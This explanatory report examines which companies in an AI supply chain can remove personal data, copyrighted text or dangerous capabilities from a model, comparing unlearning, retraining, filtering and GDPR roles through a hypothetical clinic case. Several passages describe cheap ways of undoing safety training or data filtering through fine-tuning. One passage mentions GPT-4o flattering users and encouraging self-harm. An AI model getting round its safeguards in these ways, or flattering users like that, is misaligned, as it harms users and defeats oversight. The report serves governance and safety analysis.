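# Who is responsible for removing harmful knowledge from an AI model when its developer, host and deployer differ

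## The companies behind a deployed model and what removal can mean

A large AI model often passes through several companies before anyone uses it. One company trains it, another stores or runs it, a third may adapt it to a particular line of work, and a fourth builds the application that people see. The model may hold, or be able to produce, harmful knowledge, which here means anything that somebody has good reason to want removed, such as a patient's diagnosis, most of a novel, sexual images of a real person, or help with building a weapon. Responsibility for removing it is hard to assign, partly because the company that receives a complaint can often do little about it.

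Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, trace attempts to remove something from a trained model to around 2016, when engineers and policymakers began to ask how a company could honour the EU's "right to be forgotten" after training a model on a person's data. People have since proposed the same techniques for copyright and for safety, where the target may be a skill and there may be no single record to delete.

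### Four roles, often fewer companies

The developer trains the base model. The host stores or runs a model for others, and the two kinds of host have very different powers. A model repository, such as Hugging Face, is a site where people download models that others have uploaded. A managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, runs the model on its own computers, and customers send requests to the model without receiving a copy of it. A fine-tuner trains an existing model further, on its own data or a customer's. The deployer offers the model to users, usually inside an application.

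*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST, makes similar distinctions and gives each party its own steps for limiting misuse. It is mainly for developers, since they know most about a model's design and control how it is first released.

Companies rarely keep to one role. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 13,000 public documents to chart relationships among some 9,700 organisations, and describes the result as a network with loops. OpenAI trains models, supplies them to other firms and runs a chatbot. Some cloud companies rent out computers, train models and sell applications. The *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, includes a scenario in which one company trains a base model, fine-tunes it on a customer's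 data and runs the result for that customer in its own cloud. That company is developer, fine-tuner and host at once, so a complaint to it has a fair chance of reaching someone who can help.

Responsibility is harder to assign when different parties hold these roles. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss machine learning researcher, took GPT-J, an open model from the group EleutherAI, and fine-tuned it on over 130 million posts from the "politically incorrect" board of the forum 4chan. He let the chatbot post there more than 30,000 times and uploaded the model to Hugging Face. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes the response. Researchers objected loudly, and Hugging Face had no content policy that fitted the case. Its chief executive first suggested leaving the model up with more disclaimers and without the one-click demo, but staff later blocked access completely.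 EleutherAI was the developer and Kilcher was both fine-tuner and deployer, but Hugging Face, as host, had to decide what to do about the downloads.

Companies in a chain like this also tend to know little about each other's work. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) notes that knowledge of a risk often stays with one supplier, probably for commercial reasons, and that some risks appear only when one company's component is combined with another's. A deployer can truthfully say that it doesn't know why the model contains certain information.

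### The clinic example

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) on 15 trillion tokens of text (words or pieces of words). The developer publishes the weights, and a model repository hosts them. A consultancy downloads the model and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens of a clinic's records. The clinic offers the result to its patients as an assistant, through a managed model service that it rents from a cloud company. The repository and the cloud company are both hosts, and the clinic may never have had the weights on its own machines.

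Three parties want something removed from the model behind an assistant. A patient has discovered that the assistant can repeat details from their medical record. A publisher has found that the model recites long passages from one of its books. A security agency has concluded that the model gives real help with making a biological weapon.

### Closed models and open weights

Who holds the weights strongly affects what anyone can do for these three. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights or shares them with a few chosen hosts, and everyone else uses the model through a service. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model.

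In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI gave up the option of such a reversal when it released gpt-oss-120b with open weights later that year. People were downloading that model from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A repository can take down its own copy, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review covering more than 30 countries, describes as a real barrier to casual misuse, but this doesn't remove copies on private machines and other sites.

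Corrections also have trouble reaching deployed models. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that it works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. The framework comes from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, so this view is unlikely to reflect hostility to open release.

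Both sides of this contrast need qualifying. A closed model can exist in several places. According to AWS's *Data protection* documentation, Amazon Bedrock makes a deep copy of the developer's software in accounts the developer cannot enter. Anyone can copy an open-weight model, but not everyone can run it. At two bytes per parameter, the weights in the clinic example take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a hard drive, but running a model of that size requires expensive hardware and skilled staff, which is a good reason for a clinic to rent.

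### How a model stores information, and what sits around it

During training, a model repeatedly predicts the next token in a text, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the right token slightly more likely. After trillions of these steps, the weights hold grammar, facts and style mixed together, and no group of weights is the record of a particular document. Nobody can look up a document in the weights and cleanly delete it, which is why Bogen and colleagues warn against thinking of a model as a database.

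Models do retain some training text word for word. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much fits by training models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so anything retained must be memorised. They found a capacity of roughly 3.6 bits per parameter. Their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, so applying the figure to 400 billion is a large extrapolation, but it gives about 1.4 trillion bits, or 180 gigabytes. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about a tenth of a bit per token, too little to store most of the training text verbatim.

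The average is a poor guide to any one text, though. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books and found that memorisation varied widely. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B appeared to have memorised most of several books and all of a few, so the publisher in the clinic example could easily be right.

The patient's case is different because the clinic's records are so small compared with the model. By the same arithmetic, the weights could hold over 14,000 bits for every token of those records, so the model has enough room to store the details. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 10,000 real inpatient records from a Connecticut hospital system to help with diagnosis. Diagnosis improved, but the models also regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information.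 The researchers read 200 outputs by hand and found other potentially sensitive information, such as family relationships and treatment details, in 98 of them.

A fine-tuner can leave the base weights frozen and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. According to Hugging Face's *Parameter-efficient fine-tuning* guide, a user can load, switch or delete an adapter. Hugging Face also describes merging an adapter into the base model to make the model run faster, which leaves no separate file to delete. The consultancy in the clinic example could have worked in any of these ways, and the patient cannot tell which.

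Other components outside the model also hold or block information. An application may have a retrieval store, a collection of documents it searches for material to pass to the model with each question. If the assistant repeats a diagnosis, the diagnosis may have come from this store rather than from the model's weights. Filters check what users type or what the model answers. A system prompt, which is text the deployer adds to every conversation, can instruct the model to avoid a subject, but this doesn't work consistently.

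### Four kinds of harmful knowledge and who asks

The most familiar removal requests concern personal data and usually come from the person the data describes. Requests about copied works come from the author or publisher. Requests about sexual images of real people or children come from the people shown and, for children, also from police and hotlines. In these cases the model can generate such images even though it may never have stored them. Repositories already receive requests of this kind. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites reporting that, for nearly five months, Hugging Face kept hosting some models for making sexual images of celebrities despite repeated requests to remove them.

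Usually, nobody asks for the removal of dangerous technical knowledge, meaning knowledge that gives real help with serious harm such as making biological weapons or attacking computer systems. It is not anyone's private record or property, and the victims of a future attack do not yet know who they are. Often only the developer's own testers look for it. A security agency may take an interest, as in the clinic example, and Gorwa and Veale count government security actors among those who can put informal pressure on repositories, but this pressure does not come with a request form or a deadline for reply.

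The requests also differ in what they ask for. Tan and Gong (2025), in *Lifting Data-Tracing Machine Unlearning to Knowledge-Tracing for Foundation Models*, separate requests about data, where someone can point to the items to remove, from requests about knowledge, where someone describes what the model should no longer know or be able to do. The patient can point to a record and the publisher to a book, but the agency can only describe an ability. Tan and Gong argue that regulators will often be in the agency's position because they cannot see the training data. A description leaves it unclear how much to remove. If a model must forget a public figure, it may or may not also have to forget the events that person took part in. If it must forget a biological weapon, someone has to decide how much ordinary microbiology it should lose as well.

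### Five things that "removal" can mean

A company that reports having "removed" something may have done any of five things.

Withdrawal means that a company stops offering a model but doesn't change it. Suppression means using a filter, or training the model to refuse, to stop it from producing something that its weights may still hold. If the weights are open, a determined user can get around both methods. The user can leave out the filter, and *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing.

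Unlearning means changing trained weights so that the model behaves as if it had not learned something. Researchers use the word loosely, sometimes even for filters, but the narrow sense is more useful for assigning responsibility because only someone who holds the weights can change them. Retraining means training the model again without the data in question. It is the only sure way to keep a given document from influencing the weights, although Bogen and colleagues add that the new model may still produce something similar from what it learned elsewhere. Deletion from a retrieval store means deleting a document as usual, and is by far the easiest of the five.

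The table assumes that each role belongs to a different company.

| Action | Developer | Model repository | Managed model service | Fine-tuner | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Can stop offering the base model; copies elsewhere remain | Can take down its own copy | Can stop running the model for customers | Can stop supplying its derivative | Can take the application offline |
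| Suppression | On its own service; for open weights, only in a new version | Only in demos that it runs itself | Yes, with filters | Yes, in its derivative | Yes, with filters or a system prompt |
| Unlearning | Yes, by issuing new weights | Not as a repository | Only if it has the right to alter the weights | Yes, on its derivative | Only if it holds the weights |
| Retraining | Yes | No | No | Its own fine-tuning only | No |
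| Deletion from a retrieval store | No | No | If it hosts the store, usually on the customer's instruction | Only if it runs the store | Yes |

In the retraining row, the patient's case differs from the publisher's. If the patient's details came in with the clinic's records, the consultancy can fine-tune the base model again without that patient's file. This is a much smaller job than retraining the base model, since the records amount to one token for every 150,000 that the developer used. The publisher's book was presumably among the developer's 15 trillion training tokens. Only the developer can retrain without it, at enormous cost, and the clinic's assistant would still run on the old weights until the consultancy had rebuilt its derivative on the new ones and the cloud company had swapped it in.

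## Finding where the knowledge is stored and who can take it out

The fix the patient needs depends on where the assistant gets the details, which nobody can tell from the answer alone. The companies can find out by switching off parts of the application one at a time and asking the same question after each change.

### Switching off one part at a time

1. Reproduce the output. Write down the exact question, the date, the model version and the settings, then ask the question about 20 times in fresh conversations, because a model chooses its words partly at random. Leave filters off for the whole test, or a blocked answer will look like missing knowledge.
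2. Turn off the retrieval store, web search and any memory of earlier conversations, and ask again.
3. Detach the adapter and ask again. If the fine-tuner merged it into the weights, go straight to the next step.
4. Ask a fresh copy of the developer's base model. With a single adapter the result should match step 3, but it may not if someone altered the base weights in an earlier round of training.

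| Result | Where the knowledge probably is | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Stops when the retrieval store is off | The store | The deployer, or the store's host on the deployer's instruction |
| Stops when web search is off | A public web page | The site's operator; the deployer can only block the page |
| Appears only after a user has typed the details | The conversation | The deployer, by deleting saved conversations |
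| Survives step 2 but is absent from the base model | The adapter or the derivative's weights | The fine-tuner |
| Appears in the base model too | The base weights | The developer, in a new version; a fine-tuner, in its own derivative only |
| Appears equally often for invented people | Nowhere in particular, because the model is guessing | Nobody, though a filter can block the answer |

The clinic can do the first two steps itself but needs the consultancy or the cloud company for the third. Anyone with enough hardware can do the fourth because the weights are open. If the model were closed, only the developer or one of its chosen hosts could. The patient can do little more than ask the question again, so a company that wants the patient to believe its answer should share the results of every step.

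Step 2 matters because a model can use text it has never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models from scratch after removing text about hazardous biology from the training data. They wrote 1,000 questions on the subject, and the models did well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, even though their weights held little of this knowledge. A correct answer with the retrieval store on therefore does not show that the knowledge is in the model's weights.

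For step 4, Li and colleagues made a similar comparison. They gave models 50 tokens of a text and measured how often they continued with at least 30 consecutive tokens from the original. On MIMIC-III, a collection of hospital records, the rate was 15.32% for Me-LLaMA 13B, a medical model trained on those records, and 0.10% for Llama 2 7B, a smaller model from the general-purpose family on which Me-LLaMA was built. Larger models memorise more, so size may explain part of the difference, but it is unlikely to explain a 150-fold gap. On abstracts from the research database MEDLINE, the rate was 0.50% for the medical model Meditron 7B and 0.51% for Llama 2, and the researchers suspect that Llama 2 had already been trained on them. If a fine-tuner finds that its model and the original model reproduce a text equally often, it can fairly pass the complaint to the developer.

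### Where the test misleads

A model can also be right by luck or inference. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages, all taken from the models' public training data. The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, correctly completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%).

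The researchers then measured how much of each answer already appeared in the prompt. In its basic form, their score is the length of the longest string that the prompt and answer share, divided by the length of the answer. If the prompt contains the fax number 555 0142 and the phone number is 555 0143, the score is 6/7, or about 0.86. The average score was 0.85 for phone numbers the model got right and 0.18 for those it missed. When little of the answer appeared in the prompt, the model gave almost no correct answers.

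Luo and colleagues studied contact details scattered through an enormous web collection, so their result doesn't refute what Li and colleagues found in models fine-tuned on a small set of hospital records. It does affect how to write the questions. Li and colleagues found that longer excerpts bring out more memorised text, which is a reason to quote the record at length. But a longer excerpt is also more likely to hint at the answer, so the tester has to remove any hints.

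Health information is especially easy to guess. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that has never seen a person's data but was trained on data about similar people. Given the person's address and a few demographic facts, it can infer something true about their health. To check whether a model is guessing, a tester can ask the same questions about invented patients with the same age and symptoms, or ask for details that nobody could infer, such as the date of an appointment.

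A test that looks only for exact wording can also miss some of what a model has memorised. Li and colleagues found up to twice as many possible cases of memorisation when they counted near matches as well as exact ones.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the developer has suppressed knowledge in the base model and fine-tuning brings it back. The output then disappears in step 4, which makes the fine-tuner look responsible even though the knowledge was already in the base weights. O'Brien and colleagues took a model that other researchers' methods had made unable to answer questions on hazardous biology, trained it further on ordinary encyclopedia text, and found that much of the ability returned. A fine-tuner accused of adding such knowledge should be able to show what data it trained on.

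### The test applied to the clinic's patient

Suppose the assistant tells the patient that they have type 2 diabetes and gives the date of their operation. The clinic turns off the retrieval store and asks 20 times. The assistant still mentions diabetes in 15 answers and the correct date in six.

The clinic then asks about invented patients with similar symptoms, and the model mentions diabetes in 14 of 20 answers. It may well be guessing the diagnosis, but it can't have guessed the right date six times in 20 by chance. When the consultancy detaches its adapter, the model still mentions diabetes but never the date, and a fresh copy of the base model does the same. The developer never had the clinic's records, so there is little reason to think it suppressed the date.

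The adapter is therefore the likely source of the date. The clinic should still search its retrieval store for the patient's name, because the file may be there too, and switching the store off doesn't reveal whether it is. The clinic deletes any copy it finds. The consultancy trains a new adapter without the file and deletes the old one. The assistant will probably keep guessing diabetes. Deletion won't stop that, but a filter might.

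### Why removal and suppression are separate

The diabetes guess illustrates why Bogen and colleagues distinguish suppression from removal, which takes away the influence of particular training data on the weights. A company can succeed at one and fail at the other.

Their example of removal without suppression is CommonCanvas, an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the training data included people's own photographs of the character. Suppression without removal is more common. A filter in front of the clinic's assistant could block the operation date while the adapter still held it, and the clinic might have to keep a copy of the date so that the filter could recognise it. Whether that satisfies an erasure request is a legal question.

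Researchers disagree about how narrowly to use the word "unlearning". In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) accept any method that changes a model's weights. In *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Yoon, Jun and No (2026) would reserve the word for deleting a defined set of training data. They would judge success by comparing the resulting model with one retrained without that set.

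In their notation, *D* is the training data and *F* the part to forget. Training involves chance, for example in the order of the data, so the same data can produce many different models. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces have the same probability distribution as models trained on *D* without *F*. A common approximate version requires, for every possible outcome *S*:

Pr[unlearned model in *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[retrained model in *S*] + δ

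The same must hold with the two models swapped. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, an outcome with a 10% chance after retraining can have at most about an 11% chance after unlearning.

Yoon and colleagues mainly object that many tests only count how often a model fails to answer questions about the forgotten material. A model that refuses every question gets a perfect score, even if its weights still hold the material. A model properly retrained without it would sometimes score worse, because it might work out an answer from other data. The tests also overlook skills. If a developer trained a model on someone else's worked mathematics solutions without permission, the model might stop reproducing those solutions and still be better at mathematics because of them.

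There are reasonable objections to the strict definition. Often nobody can afford to retrain a large model for comparison, and for many purposes it is enough that users can't get the information. Yoon and colleagues accept that both points matter in practice but want companies to call the result something other than unlearning. Tan and Gong want a broader definition that includes requests that describe knowledge, though they admit that nobody has a principled way to measure success for those. The strict definition is more useful to someone checking a company's reply. "We unlearned your file" should mean that the company can name the file and the model it used for comparison.

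### Retraining and replaying the training

In *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, a report written in 2024 for the European Data Protection Board, Shrishak calls retraining the effective way to erase data, but points out that it works only if the developer still has the training data. The developer must also find every copy of the document to be erased.

The cost of retraining in the clinic example can be roughly estimated from the rule of thumb that training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, price an hour on an H100, a common AI chip, at $4 and assume that training achieves about a third of the chip's top speed. On those figures, the computing for one pass over the clinic's records with the 400-billion-parameter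 model costs around $800, and retraining the base model costs around $120 million. Staff and testing would add to both figures, but the consultancy still couldn't seriously argue that retraining is too expensive, while the developer plainly could.

A developer can reduce the retraining needed to delete a document by planning ahead. In SISA, a method Shrishak describes, the developer splits the data into separate shards, trains a model on each and combines their outputs. To delete a document, it retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, that is a twentieth of the work of retraining every model. Bogen and colleagues write that a developer can't convert an existing model to this design, and that such methods remain very expensive for large generative models.

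Another approach is to record a training run in enough detail to replay it. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) did this for models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. The system saves copies of the model during training. It also logs the examples used at each step, the random seed and the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. When someone asks for an example to be deleted, the system goes back to the last copy saved before that example first appeared. It then repeats the later steps, replacing the example with a blank that has no effect on the weights.

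For the 2.8-billion-parameter model, Abdullah X deleted 1,013 of 20,256 records. All 2,775,208,960 numbers in the replayed model matched those from a separate run of the same procedure that still had access to the full data. This is a strong result, but the two runs shared most of their code, so a bug could have affected both. The experiments also covered only an extra stage of training on a single chip, and exact repetition is harder on the thousands of chips a large developer uses.

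Replay is also slow. The deletion took 3,136 seconds, against 3,183 for the original run. If a run reads every record once and a request covers *m* records scattered at random, replay repeats about *m*/(*m* + 1) of the run on average, which is half for one record and 95% for 20. If the consultancy had gone through the clinic's records three times, a single patient's file would first appear, on average, halfway through the first pass. The consultancy would then have to repeat about five-sixths of the work, so it might as well start again. It would have to start again if it lacked either a log or a saved copy from the original run.

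Exact deletion doesn't guarantee a visible change either. Abdullah X also removed 400 of 4,000 questions and answers about fictional authors from the training data of a smaller Llama model. The new weights met the study's definition of exact deletion, but the model's scores on the deleted questions hardly changed. Nobody had measured those scores before training, so the model may never have learned much from the questions.

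### Approximate unlearning and how to check it

Most unlearning methods are approximate. Gradient ascent, for example, runs ordinary training in reverse on the text to be forgotten. RMU disturbs the model's internal signals when it processes text about a chosen subject, and is designed to keep them steady on everything else. Both methods take much less computation than retraining a large model, but they can also damage related knowledge because the same weights serve many purposes.

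Deletion is difficult to verify. Researchers often use a membership inference attack, a method for guessing whether a text was in the training data. If the attack does no better than chance, they count the deletion as a success. Shrishak considers this unreliable, since the attack may also do no better than chance on a well-built model that has forgotten nothing. Inspecting the weights doesn't prove deletion either, because two models can end up with similar weights after training on entirely different data.

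Yoon and colleagues recommend comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one on several kinds of question. They also recommend giving both models the same harmless further training. If the deleted material then comes back only in the unlearned model, the unlearning did not fully remove it.

This is a good test, but if the consultancy can afford to train a comparison model without the patient's file, it should just give the clinic that model. Approximate unlearning is mainly useful where retraining costs too much, as with the publisher's book, and then the best comparison, a fully retrained model, isn't available. Yoon and colleagues suggest substitutes, such as a smaller retraining study or a saved copy of the model from before it saw the data. A developer that uses a substitute should explain what the substitute can't establish.

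### Unlearning dangerous knowledge or never teaching it

The security agency can't name a set of documents, so the strict definition of unlearning doesn't fit its request. It needs to know how much effort it would take to get the ability back. On this measure, leaving the material out of the training data has done much better than trying to remove it later.

The main evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who used a keyword list to flag documents that might concern hazardous biology. In one version, a small classifier then decided which flagged documents to keep. The stricter version, without the classifier, removed about 8% of documents, and even the version with it added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the remaining text. These models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge and no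 worse on general tests.

Filtering and the best methods applied after training performed about equally well until the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models withstood training on about 300 million tokens of text on the filtered subject, more than ten times what the other methods withstood. They also still lacked that knowledge after ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text. This matters to a company like the consultancy, which could accidentally undo a developer's unlearning through such fine-tuning.

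Rathi and Radford (2026) strengthened the comparison in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and hid individual words and phrases, whereas earlier filters had dropped whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did as poorly on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. When they dropped whole documents instead, the equivalent fraction was about 1/30. The word-level filter was also ten times more robust to further training than a leading unlearning method.

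In *DETER* (November 2026), Glarou and Jaggi filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of those documents for brief rounds of gradient ascent throughout training. At one billion parameters, the model needed 20 times as much further training as a filtered model to reach an unfiltered model's performance on medical text. Applying RMU after filtering raised the requirement to only 1.5 times that of filtering alone, so the timing of the suppression seems to matter a great deal.

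These ratios are large, but the absolute amounts are small. Glarou and Jaggi's factor of 20 corresponds to about two million tokens, a fiftieth of the clinic's records. Maiwald and colleagues, some of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, estimate that reversing the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* would take less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable text. In their own experiments, they removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict properties of proteins. The filtering worked selectively and had more effect on larger models, but restoring the lost performance cost at most about $80, even for the largest model, which had three billion parameters.

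O'Brien and colleagues accept that the need for computing power is a weak barrier and put more hope in the difficulty of finding good data. The hazardous-biology dataset they used, a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material, cost over $200,000 to make along with its accompanying tests. That is a plausible defence against an amateur, but a well-funded group could pay, and the defence is weaker where the excluded data is easy to obtain. Filtering also can't stop a model from using a document that someone gives it, as results on the open-book questions showed.

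Some researchers are trying to make the knowledge detachable. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes adding extra parts to a model, concentrating hazardous knowledge in them, cutting them out before release, and then applying a light round of RMU to whatever remains. A developer can keep a complete version for trusted users, an advantage that Maiwald and colleagues point out in similar methods. The evidence is still limited. The experiments in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), which take a related approach, used models with at most 254 million parameters and targeted harmless knowledge, such as Spanish.

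### Why correcting the base model doesn't correct its derivatives

All the more durable methods require action before the developer releases the weights. A later correction leaves existing derivatives as they were.

If *W* is the original base weights and Δ is the change made by the consultancy's fine-tuning, the clinic's model is *W* + Δ. If the developer publishes corrected weights *W*′, the clinic's model doesn't change and keeps everything it inherited from *W*. Fine-tuning is unlikely to have removed the unwanted material by accident. Li and colleagues found that up to 87% of what medical models had memorised in an earlier stage of training survived later fine-tuning.

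If the consultancy kept its adapter separate, it can try attaching the adapter to the new base model to get *W*′ + Δ, but it computed Δ to fit *W*. If the developer made only a small adjustment, the adapter may still work, though the consultancy should test whether it brings back what the developer suppressed. If the developer retrained from scratch, the new weights have a different internal arrangement and the old adapter is almost certainly useless. The consultancy and everyone else who built on the original must then fine-tune again. The developer's most thorough repair therefore creates the most work for these companies, which gives them a reason to stay with the old version.

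The consultancy can try to unlearn the publisher's book in the clinic's model without waiting for the developer. That gives the publisher only the weaker assurance of approximate methods, and every other derivative will still contain the book. The agency is in a worse position because no company can now provide lasting removal from weights that people have already downloaded. The developer could have filtered the biology out before release, and it can still do so for its next model.

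## Deciding who is responsible for personal data in a model

The clinic's tests traced the patient's operation date to the adapter. In the EU, who must now remove the date depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Most GDPR duties rest on the controller, the party that decides why and how to use personal data. Joint controllers make those decisions together, and a processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. These roles apply to a set of weights only if the weights contain personal data, and European authorities have disagreed about whether they can.

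### Whether the weights contain personal data

Under GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, an authority considers all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify them. If none of these means could identify a person, the information is anonymous and GDPR doesn't cover it.

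The main guidance on models is the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The EDPB is the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. It rejected the idea that training always makes personal data anonymous. In its view, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two things are both insignificant for every person in the training data:

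- the likelihood that someone could extract that person's data directly from the model
- the likelihood that queries would produce the data, whether or not the user was trying to get it.

An output filter can help protect against extraction through queries, but not against someone who holds the weights. The EDPB expects authorities to consider who can access the model, so a developer will find it harder to show that an open-weight model is anonymous than one only its employees can use. The controller has to document its claim of anonymity. If the documents don't convince the authority, the authority may find that the controller has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.

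The EDPB gives no figure for "insignificant". Suppose a model reveals a patient's diagnosis in one of every 1,000 answers on average. A test of 20 questions would miss it 98% of the time, but someone who downloaded the weights and asked 1,000 times would have a 63% chance of seeing it. A short test that reveals no personal data is therefore poor evidence that the model is anonymous. Even a short test can give good evidence that a model is not anonymous, though, and the clinic got the right operation date in six out of 20 answers just by asking.

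The EDPB considers that a model can't be anonymous if its purpose is to supply personal data it was trained on, such as one built to imitate a particular person's voice, so these models don't need to be tested for anonymity. The clinic's assistant is one of them if the clinic wanted it to recall individual records.

*Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), a discussion paper that Hamburg's data protection authority published five months before the EDPB's opinion, argues that language models store no personal data. A model splits the name "Mia Müller" into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". None of these tokens refers to anyone, and training records only how tokens relate to one another. By contrast, the EU Court of Justice has applied the term "personal data" to information such as exam answers and vehicle numbers, which point to a particular person.

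The Hamburg DPA accepts that researchers have extracted training text, especially from fine-tuned models. But it thinks such attacks may take disproportionate effort and may be illegal in Germany. An attacker would also need the original training data to tell a real detail from an invented one.

If Hamburg is right, the patient has rights over the assistant's inputs and outputs but none over the weights, and might be able to demand only a good filter. Merely storing a model would not count as processing personal data, so a repository would have no role under data protection law.

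The argument from tokens is weak. Any computer file consists of small units that refer to nobody, and the EDPB points out that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection. Denmark's government lawyers, Kammeradvokaten, made a similar point in *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet og statslige dataanvarliges databeskyttelsesretlige forpligtelser* (2025), a memo on whether Danish authorities could use Microsoft 365 Copilot. They thought it made no difference that a model holds information in fragments if users can very probably retrieve the fragments together. They concluded that the courts would most likely find personal data in Copilot's models.

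The argument from effort is stronger, but it applies better to a base model trained on the web than to the clinic's derivative model. The patient knows the date of the operation and the clinic has the records, so either can check an answer, and neither had to attack the model to get it. Li and colleagues' results on hospital records also make it hard to dismiss such leaks as oddities.

Other authorities are divided. Denmark's data protection authority normally treats a model as something like a statistical report, so it let the municipality of Sønderborg publish a model. Kammeradvokaten accepts this as a starting point, except for large language models. The German federal authority, BfDI (2025), states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025)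 cites research suggesting that memorising facts is a useful feature of these models, so developers are unlikely to eliminate the problem by technical means.

Kammeradvokaten found in October 2025 that no court had settled the question. The EDPB's opinion doesn't bind courts, but the board expects national authorities to take the "utmost account" of it. A company that fine-tunes a model on a small set of patient records should therefore assume that the fine-tuned model contains personal data unless it can show otherwise.

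### The EU's pending change to the definition

The European Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under a draft recital in papers from the Council of the EU (2026), information would be personal data only for an organisation with means reasonably likely to identify the person. The same weights could then be personal data for the clinic, which knows its patients, but not for a cloud company that doesn't know them.

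This has not become law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October, and White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reported that it keeps the existing definition. The Council would instead move some of the criteria for identifying people from the GDPR's preamble into its binding text and ask the EDPB for an opinion on anonymisation. Negotiations could not start because the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own position.

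Hosts may still try a version of the Commission's argument. As the IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition* explains, the Commission was responding to a September 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice treated pseudonymised data as personal data only in some circumstances. But pseudonymised data has codes in place of names, so a model that produces a patient's name along with the date is not a comparable case.

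### Assigning a role to each use of the data

One company can be a controller for one use of personal data and a processor for another, so responsibility usually has to be decided for each use, not for the model as a whole. IMY, the Swedish data protection authority, does this for fine-tuning in *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), written after it spent three months advising Eggsplain, a company that supplies AI hardware and applications. To identify the controller, IMY asks who decides the purpose and the "essential means", such as whose data to use, what kinds, and how long to keep it.

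A supplier that fine-tunes a model on its own initiative to sell to many customers is normally the controller for any personal data used in that training, because it chose the data and decided what to do with the result. CNIL, the French data protection authority, reaches the same conclusion about a provider that adjusts a pre-trained model with a dataset it assembled for its own purposes.

If a customer commissions the work, sets the purpose, supplies or selects the training data and decides what the model should be good at, IMY would normally treat the customer as controller and the supplier as processor. The supplier can still choose tools, methods and some technical settings.

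A supplier and customer who develop an application together are joint controllers if both help decide the purpose and essential means of using the data. Working together or hoping to profit from the same product isn't enough.

Guidance differs on whether a processor may make technical choices. CNIL lists hardware and software among the essential means, while IMY, following older EDPB guidelines, treats them as practical matters that a processor may decide. Under IMY's approach, the consultancy could choose between a separate adapter and a merged model without becoming a controller. That choice affects how easily anyone can delete a record later, so the clinic would be wise to make it itself.

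IMY assesses later use of the application separately. The customer is normally the controller when it uses the application in its own work, even if the supplier was the controller for the fine-tuning. A supplier that runs the technical environment may be a processor for that use, but a supplier that never handles the personal data normally has no role in it.

Roles can also change over time. The consultancy might fine-tune a model for the clinic, and the two might then agree to develop it into a product for other clinics. That development would be a new, joint activity, but the roles for the original fine-tuning would stay the same. According to the Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch, it is doubtful that anyone can separate the cases so precisely in practice. One training run could serve both a customer and the supplier's own product. It helps to ask who chose the data and who may reuse the result.

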